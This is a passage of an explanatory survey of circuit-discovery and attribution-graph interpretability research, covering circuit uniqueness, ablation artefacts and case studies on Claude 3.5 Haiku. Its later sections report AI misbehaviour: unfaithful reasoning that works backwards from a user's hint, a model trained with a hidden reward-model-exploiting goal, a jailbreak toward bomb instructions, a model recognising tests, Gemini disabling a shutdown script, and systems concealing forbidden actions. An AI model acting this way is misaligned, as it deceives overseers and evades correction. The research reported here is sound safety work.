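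A high score doesn't prove that the labels are right. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the score is the same whichever one the label names. An explanation can also score well because it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Causal scrubbing never became standard. In a later review, one of its developers from Redwood Research suggested that this was partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad.

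### Pushing features up and down

Researchers test attribution graphs with interventions like those on the Dallas prompt. These interventions confirm a graph's direct edges almost automatically, so the stronger test is whether they also have the indirect effects the graph predicts. If feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, suppressing A should weaken both B and C and make the word less likely.

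Ameisen and colleagues tested the circuit Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 + 59. Their graph showed one path computing the last digit and others estimating the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

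In another test, researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. Rankings of how strongly features influenced one another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with rankings of the measured effects. Counting indirect paths through the graph predicted a feature's effect on the model's output better than counting only direct edges.

A graph predicts the effects of a change more reliably over a few layers than over many. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement model that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the true effect. Errors built up with each further layer. The predicted direction became gradually less accurate, but the predicted size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders.

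Researchers often have to push features well beyond their usual range to change the model's output. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" feature barely affected the model's preference for "DAG", but setting it to −5 times its normal value had a larger effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. An effect that appears only at such extreme values shows that a feature can influence the answer, but not how much it usually does.

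In May 2026, Anthropic reported a preliminary way to predict which features will change the answer when suppressed. When a model was asked the colour of grass, two features related to green were active. They responded to similar texts and promoted similar words, but only one of them changed the answer when suppressed, from green to red. That feature led to later features about naming colours, while the other led to features about numerical colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

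Claude Opus 4.7 then tried to identify the influential feature in each of ten groups of three to five similar ones. A score of 0 meant it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give about 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, it scored 0.457. Adding each feature's strongest later connections lowered the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature promotes lowered it to 0.355. Connections therefore help, but the predictions are still poor, and ten groups is a small sample.

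### Does ablation test an unnatural model?

Every test in this section changes activations, so it may put the model in a state that never occurs on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often do this. Some of these states are harmless, but in others a patch can restore the right answer by activating mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use.

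Even a simple ablation has side effects, because it changes how layer normalisation rescales the rest of the residual stream. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates that this change in scaling may account for 30% of the apparent self-repair of heads' direct effects.

One way to reduce the damage from replacing a component's activations is to use only values that the component produces on real prompts. This is why Redwood Research prefers values from other prompts to zeros or averages. These realistic values may still form an unrealistic combination. Redwood's most detailed explanation of the parentheses model, for example, combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run. Another way to reduce the damage is optimal ablation, which replaces activations with learned constants.

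Another approach is to correct or detect unnatural activations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a model of normal activations and used it to move altered ones back into the normal range. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, instead measures how far a patched activation is from its usual distribution:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

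Here a is the activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. By default, the library flags activations with D above 2, and treats them as harmful if the patch also has a large effect. That threshold is far too low for long vectors, since a typical draw from a normal distribution with 768 dimensions has a D of about 28. Patching a component that really is important should also have a large effect.

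Researchers need cases where they know which interventions are misleading to check such detectors. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* creates these cases by adding extra pathways to a trained model. The pathways have no effect on the normal test prompts, so a patch that works through one of them isn't using the model's natural mechanism.

### What a report of a circuit should include

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that studies often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference prompts unstated. A careful report should give all three, along with:

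- *The circuit's size:* what the nodes are, whether the circuit specifies token positions, and what share of the edges it keeps.
- *Comparisons:* the scores of the full model, an empty circuit and random circuits of the same size.
- *New prompts:* results on prompts that the researchers did not use to find the circuit, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).
- *Variation:* the spread across prompts and the worst cases. By uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's calculation, 1,282 random prompts are enough to be 95% confident that the sample's 96th percentile is no lower than the true 95th.
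- *Removal:* what happens when the circuit is ablated, and whether other components compensate.
- *Labels:* which ones the researchers tested, and how.

No single experiment fully checks a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching to restore the behaviour, ablation to destroy it, and patching of unrelated activations as a control.

The IOI circuit consists of 26 attention heads at specified token positions in GPT-2 small. When the other heads' outputs are replaced with averages from prompts with three different names, and the MLPs run as usual, the model keeps 87% of its average logit difference. Saying only that the circuit "explains 87% of the behaviour" leaves out too much, including the metric and what replaced the other heads' outputs.

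## Is there only one circuit to find?

Researchers speak of "the IOI circuit" as if GPT-2 small had exactly one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues use the name Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis for the assumption that each function of a network has a unique or nearly unique mechanism. Common ways of scoring discovery methods, such as comparing the circuit a method finds with one that people found by hand, also rely on this assumption.

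The definition of a circuit doesn't guarantee that there is only one, since adding an idle edge to a faithful subgraph produces another faithful subgraph. More importantly, very different subgraphs can pass the same tests. A node that computes max(a, b) allows two, one through a and one through b, and backup heads give real models some of the same redundancy.

### Every circuit in a toy network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively for circuits. One was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). They ran each possible subgraph with all other nodes and edges deleted, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

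They then tried to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates. XOR, for example, can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". A labelling was valid if the gates' values matched the neurons' activations throughout the circuit. The average circuit had about 536 valid labellings, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps under patching. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

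The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. The 85 circuits don't have to be minimal, so some may differ only by an unnecessary connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so many labels fit a neuron equally well. A varied set of prompts would rule out more of them. But neither the usual criteria nor a preference for the sparsest explanation could narrow the candidates to one.

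Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control a model, but someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answer has to choose between explanations that contradict each other.

### How much circuits change between runs

A language model has too many subgraphs to test them all, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this mainly with EAP-IG, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, so identical circuits score 1.

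When they resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times, the average index was 0.561. The larger models gave less consistent circuits than GPT-2 small. Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching, the effect of an edge in GPT-2 small varied between prompts by about half its average size, and EAP's estimates varied by more than their average. Averaging over 100 prompts cuts the uncertainty tenfold, so a strong edge should still stand out, but an edge near the cut-off can easily move in or out of the circuit.

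The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. On the Greater-Than task in the chat version of Llama, two runs of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The runs differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in what replaced the ablated values. The circuits shared only 3 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet each gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts.

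Other results are weaker evidence against a unique circuit. The IOI circuits for the same model had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. We can learn little about a model from the difference between two bad circuits. Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability, which better estimates or more data could reduce, from non-uniqueness, which would remain even with unlimited data.

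### Two IOI circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues searched directly for circuits that differ. They used DiscoGP, the mask-training method whose subgraphs must do the task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one subgraph, they ran the search again with a penalty on reusing its edges:

overlap penalty = (λ / |E|) Σ_{e ∈ R} p_e

Here R is the set of edges already found, p_e measures how strongly the new mask favours keeping edge e, |E| is the number of edges in the full graph, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

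For IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave two subgraphs, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Both preferred the right name on every prompt. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges

so the real overlap is about twice that, in spite of the penalty. The two subgraphs also use many of the same components. They share 64.2% of their combined nodes, although this is partly because each contains more than two thirds of all the nodes. They differ mainly in how the components are connected.

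Without the penalty, the overlap is much larger. Two runs that differed only in their random starting point shared 292 edges, about 11 times as many as expected by chance. The search therefore clearly tends to select certain edges, but most of them aren't necessary.

Only 20 edges appeared in all 20 such runs, and only 11 did with the penalty. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence against a common core, but requiring an edge to appear in every run is very strict. An edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all 20 only about 12% of the time.

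The overlap between circuits from different runs also depends on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with two objectives. The lowest overlap between any two runs was 6.4% when the circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34.0% when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Fewer circuits can meet the second objective because it is more demanding.

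### A subgraph of three edges

The 11 edges that survived all 20 runs with the penalty were over 90% accurate by themselves. Chen and colleagues searched within them for an even smaller subgraph and found one with three edges, which form a chain:

1. From the embedding to the first MLP.
2. From that MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10.
3. From that head to the output.

With everything else set to zero, this chain chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It probably doesn't work the way the full model does. Head 7 in layer 10 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which normally *lower* the logit of the right name. In this chain, the head's query and key receive no input, so it must attend equally to every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that suppresses whatever it attends to should suppress "John" more. If that is how the chain works, it solves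 the task by counting names, without the name movers or the S-inhibition heads.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the model needed each of the three edges. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so something else must explain the drop after removing a second.

Searches that were not allowed to use the three edges failed to reach 80% accuracy on IOI. They succeeded when all the prompts had the same order of names, and Chen and colleagues conclude that no part of the chain is essential. But if the order is fixed, the right answer is always in the same position. A subgraph can then succeed by copying the name in that position, without detecting which name is repeated.

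### Why many subgraphs might agree

Chen and colleagues attribute their results to the enormous number of possible subgraphs. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the output. There are far more subgraphs than distinguishable outputs, so some very different subgraphs must give nearly the same output.

For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges out of 20. If each edge contributes between −1 and 1, the total lies between −10 and 10. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves at most 201 possible totals, so at least 920 sets must share the same rounded total. The exact totals of these sets differ by at most 0.1, which doesn't change the model's answer if the right answer leads by a large enough margin.

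The argument weakens as the behaviour becomes more detailed. With outputs on three prompts, there are 201³, or about 8.1 million, combinations, so 184,756 sets no longer guarantee a match. The theorem also treats the effects of edges as approximately additive. More importantly, the counting argument shows only that two subgraphs match *each other*, and Chen and colleagues have to assume that the subgraphs' outputs are close to the full model's. The theory makes non-uniqueness plausible, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 small has two separate circuits for IOI.

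### Are both circuits at work in the model?

Chen and colleagues' experiments don't establish their claim that the alternative subgraphs, unlike backup heads, are already active in normal operation. The search adjusts each subgraph until it works with all the other edges set to zero, which never happens when the model processes real text. A successful search shows what some parts of the model can do under that condition, but they may do something different when everything else is running.

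The results for A's complement, meaning all the edges outside A, also cast doubt on whether B is an independent route to the answer. The complement contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, along with about 30,000 others. If B were independent, it should still work with A removed, but the complement chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, no better than guessing.

B does not act as a backup when A is removed. The 96 edges they share may be crucial to both subgraphs, which would mean that A and B have an important core in common. Running B by itself without those edges would test this. Alternatively, the other 30,000 edges may interfere with B, so that B works only because the search silenced them. The training objective also rewarded A for making its complement fail, so the search may have picked edges whose removal disrupts the rest of the model.

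### Different edges, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. They had models copy a word from a sequence of unrelated words. The prompt has five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five again, so the model should continue with the target. They took the words from one of four frequency bands, or from all four in proportion to their natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

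The overlaps between circuits give little support to the idea that the models use separate mechanisms for rare and frequent words, since two circuits from the same frequency band were almost as different as two from different bands. The models had seemed to treat rare words differently because, in Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were larger and reached 92.1% accuracy on more frequent words, while circuits for frequent words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones.

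| Model size (parameters) | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions | Benefit of band-specific edges on other bands, relative to their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
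| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

To get the last column, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Edges that seemed specific to rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones.

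The edges found in all five conditions performed poorly as a circuit on their own, especially in larger models. But the edges found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Chen and colleagues' shrinking intersection calls for the same caution, because an edge missing from one run can still belong to a stable core.

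Bayat Makou and colleagues also patched the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the patched-in prompt at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results, although in one of the five models, circuits did slightly better on their own band.

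Finding no difference is convincing only if the tests could have found one. To check that theirs could, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorised table. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention and using the table depended on MLPs. The circuits for the two rules overlapped with a Jaccard index of only 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

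The tests can therefore detect a clean separation in a small model, but they might miss a subtler one in a pretrained model. They also keep or remove each edge at all token positions at once, so they could miss two bands using the same edge at different positions.

### Keeping edges the search rejected

A loose evaluation method can make a circuit look more complete than it is. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps clean values only on the selected edges. *Source-level* evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing edges clean if at least one of them is in the circuit. Selecting one of the 409 edges that leave a first-layer head in GPT-2 small would keep the other 408 clean as well.

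The edges shared by Pythia-1.4B's circuits across all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. This gap of 85 percentage points was the largest, while the smallest model had a gap of 22 points. Source-level evaluation is reasonable for claims about which *components* matter, but it can't show that a particular set of connections is enough.

### What the variation could mean

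One reading is that the model contains several routes that each produce the behaviour independently. To show this, researchers would have to disable one circuit in an otherwise intact model and find that another still produces the behaviour. The second circuit must already be active on a normal run, so a backup head that is inactive then would not count. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider their results compatible with this reading but not decisive. For Chen and colleagues' pair, the failure of A's complement counts against it.

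The same variation could come from one mechanism with many interchangeable descriptions. Suppose ten edges each add 1 to the logit difference, and a circuit passes the test if it reaches 7. Any seven of the ten edges are enough, so there are 120 equally good seven-edge circuits. Some pairs of these circuits share only four edges, and no edge is in all 120, yet all ten edges contribute every time the model runs. The broad transfer between Pythia circuits fits this explanation well.

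Noise from the methods adds to the variation. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from ACDC just by changing the order in which it tested heads within a layer, and from EAP by changing the names in the prompts. In the Pythia models, 87–93% of the edges specific to one band appeared in only one of three runs on that band.

The last two readings have the stronger support, and they can both be true. Neither means that every difference between circuits is superficial. In IOI, for example, the same head receives different signals when the names appear in a different order. A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms, so a faithful circuit doesn't prove that all the prompts involve the same computation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG on an even mix of prompts from two tasks in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The circuit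 it found was faithful to both tasks, while a circuit found on either task alone was not.

### Working with more than one circuit

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times on fresh data and keeping the edges found in most runs. For models with a billion parameters or more, they suggest at least five runs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a similar rule, but finds a circuit for each prompt and keeps the components that appear in a chosen share of those circuits.

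A majority vote can also remove something essential. If any one of four edges is enough to produce the behaviour and each run keeps a different one, no edge reaches a majority and the vote drops all four. The combined circuit therefore needs its own edge-level faithfulness test.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to resample the prompts at least 100 times and report how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The Pythia circuits all fall below that, although their overlaps come from fresh samples of words instead of resampled prompts. Those circuits were still largely interchangeable in use, so a low index is a reason not to attach much meaning to individual edges, but it doesn't show that the circuits compute different things. To claim that two groups of prompts use different mechanisms,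 a researcher should run each group's circuit on the other group's prompts and show that it does worse there.

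## How much has circuit tracing explained in large models?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) contains the best-known case studies of a commercial model. It uses attribution graphs to study about ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The Dallas prompt is its introductory example. The harder cases are about how the model writes a line of verse, when it declines to answer, and whether its written reasoning matches its computation.

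### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced "rabbit" backwards, they found an important part of the graph at the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word. The "rabbit" features also made "like" more probable in the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

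Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit". Activating features for "green" instead gave a line ending in "green". These changes affected the last word only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" features made the line end with the matching word 70% of the time.

The injections show that such features can control a line, and the suppression shows that they did in this couplet. It is less clear how often the model plans like this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed them or the model may not have planned.

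### Adding numbers without being asked to

To find the last digit of 36 + 59, Haiku uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of academic references.

In one prompt, the model had to complete a citation with the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the model answered 1998. The feature therefore contributes to addition in general, not only in prompts that look like sums.

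When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the standard method of carrying the 1, but the graph showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

### Declining to answer about unknown people

Michael Batkin is a name Haiku doesn't recognise, and when asked which sport he plays, it responds that it can't answer. Its "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation with the assistant, so Haiku declines unless "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, as happens when the question is about Michael Jordan.

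Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. But inhibiting these features on the Jordan question only sometimes made the model sound unsure, and activating "unknown name" features there wasn't enough to make it decline to answer. Most effects required unusually strong interventions.

The same features helped explain why Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and strongly inhibiting them made the model decline to answer. Apparently his name was familiar enough to trigger an answer even without information about his papers.

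### Written reasoning that doesn't match the computation

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. In one, Haiku wrote that it would find the square root of 0.64 by taking the square root of 64, and the graph showed it doing so. In another, it wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423, but it had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

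In the third example, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's answer for the cosine away from 0.8. Changing the suggested answer also changed the reasoning to fit, whereas in the square-root example the model kept reaching the right answer.

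The researchers already suspected what they would find, so this was easier than searching for dishonest reasoning without a hypothesis. The graph also can't show why the model attended to the suggested answer.

Another study was closer to a safety audit. It examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One feature for these biases was active in all 100 test conversations, but on only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Inhibiting this and related features reduced the probability that the model would start adding an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. These features mattered less when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. Other pathways, which training had apparently built in directly, provided most of the support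 for that answer.

### How often tracing works, and how long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They chose their case studies from the successes, and even in these case studies they explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

A trained person can often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes. Understanding the overall picture takes one to two hours, not including the time needed to test it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, gives a similar figure of a few hours per circuit, for prompts of only tens of words.

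Each graph normally explains one output token, so at one hour per graph, explaining a full 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 hours. Nobody would need to trace every token, but choosing the ones that matter is a separate problem, and reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer. Automatic labelling saves time, but it can't recover a path that ends at an error node.

Leaving out attention can also lead to the wrong prediction. In one case study, a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, got Haiku to begin complying with a request for bomb-making instructions. Haiku refused only when it started a new sentence. Suppressing the "new sentence" features with the attention patterns frozen made it refuse more directly. When the attention patterns were allowed to change, the same intervention made it continue to comply.

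These gaps limit what researchers can conclude from an audit. They can test a hidden goal that tracing finds, but Lindsey and colleagues consider finding nothing only weak evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

### Replications on open models

Later in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a report on Neuronpedia. It describes several independent implementations of attribution graphs, which reproduced many of the original findings in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the Dallas prompt again showed both the two-step route through "Texas" and the shortcut.

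Circuit tracing has also been applied to how Llama-3.2-1B continues "Because the suspect changed the file". The next words could be "he was arrested", if "the file" belongs to the first clause, or "was discarded", if it starts the second. The graph contained features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and changing them changed how the model continued.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisited the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 and found some features that respond only to start years ending near 11 and promote larger numbers, and others that promote large numbers whatever the start year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. This account is more fragmented than the one produced by patching heads and MLPs, probably because transcoder training favours features that are rarely active.

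The joint report gives a similar warning about addition. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits. A transcoder can match an MLP's outputs and still break up a structure that the model uses as a whole. Many graphs had so many error nodes that the researchers couldn't trace the important circuits.

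### How large a subgraph does the full output need?

Most circuits have to reproduce only one number, such as the logit difference between two names. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a model is needed to reproduce its whole next-token distribution, using ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and about 5,000 passages from Wikipedia.

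Their method, s-Trace, scores an edge by the size of the vector it carries, as a share of the total for all edges into the same node. It then builds a subgraph of a chosen size by greedy search from the final token, and the remaining edges contribute nothing. The error is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities P and the subgraph's probabilities Q:

δ = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

The sum includes every token in the vocabulary. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the subgraph gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the error is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2.

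The graph has a separate edge for each pair of token positions that a head connects, so the graph for a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million edges on a 100-token prompt. The numbers in the second column come from this count.

| Share of edges kept | Edges out of 5 million | What the subgraph recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Under 500 | Very little |
| About 0.1% | 5,000 | The most likely token |
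| About 1% | 50,000 | The top 40–60% of the probability mass |

Recovering more than 60% of the probability mass took roughly ten times as many edges again. The smallest useful subgraphs consisted mainly of edges in early layers, and the edges added after that came increasingly from attention heads in later layers. The subgraphs also needed more edges when the model was less certain of the next token.

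These results are compatible with small circuits, as long as those circuits are claimed to explain only narrow behaviours. An IOI circuit only has to account for the choice between two names, while an s-Trace has to include the general processing that any text needs. In Qwen3-14B, the 20% of components that appeared most often supplied 80% of the edges in the 0.1% subgraphs, so prompts share much of this processing. A faithful circuit for one choice may therefore explain little of the rest of the distribution. Even the 5,000 edges that recover the top token are far too many for a person to examine one at a time.

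A better method might need fewer edges than these sizes suggest, but nobody has shown how many fewer. Kervadec and colleagues approximate the best subgraph because they can't search for it exactly, and their scores are close to those of information flow routes, which did poorly on the MIB benchmark. Setting the missing edges to zero can also cause damage unrelated to lost information.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

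*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, explained why the team had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods left errors that showed no sign of going away, self-repair made interventions hard to interpret, and most existing techniques struggled with long reasoning and with agents that use tools.

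Models had also begun to behave in ways that made more practical research possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector representing this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from a sparse autoencoder.

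Google DeepMind now recommends choosing a task that measures progress towards a safety goal and trying the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script, the team read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had caused the behaviour. Clarifying the prompt solved the problem, so the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. The team still calls attribution graphs a standard tool for anyone who already has trained transcoders, and values such methods for finding things nobody thought to look for.

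Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text may no longer be enough to catch misbehaviour. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

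Tracing has an obvious role in investigating the causes of such behaviour, but other tools are taking over part of it. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version of its Jacobian lens, which uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The lens can reveal an intermediate step such as "Texas" without a transcoder. Unlike an attribution graph, it doesn't show which earlier components produced that step.

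### The case for still seeking full explanations

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that the new standard will gradually push out research aimed at understanding. Interpretability is expensive, and judging it against cheaper methods that ignore a model's internals favours whichever method performs better, whether or not it explains anything. The essay also criticises tools that describe activations in words, because the descriptions can include thoughts the model never had, and users can't trace which part of the activation led to a description.

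One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that scientists can rarely predict what a breakthrough will be good for, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and wants part of the field to continue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

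The rhyming study is a good argument for open-ended tracing. The researchers had set out to show that Haiku didn't plan ahead, and a test designed around that expectation might have looked only at the end of the line. The study is a weaker argument for seeking a complete explanation, because the researchers found the plan with a method that leaves most of the model unexplained.
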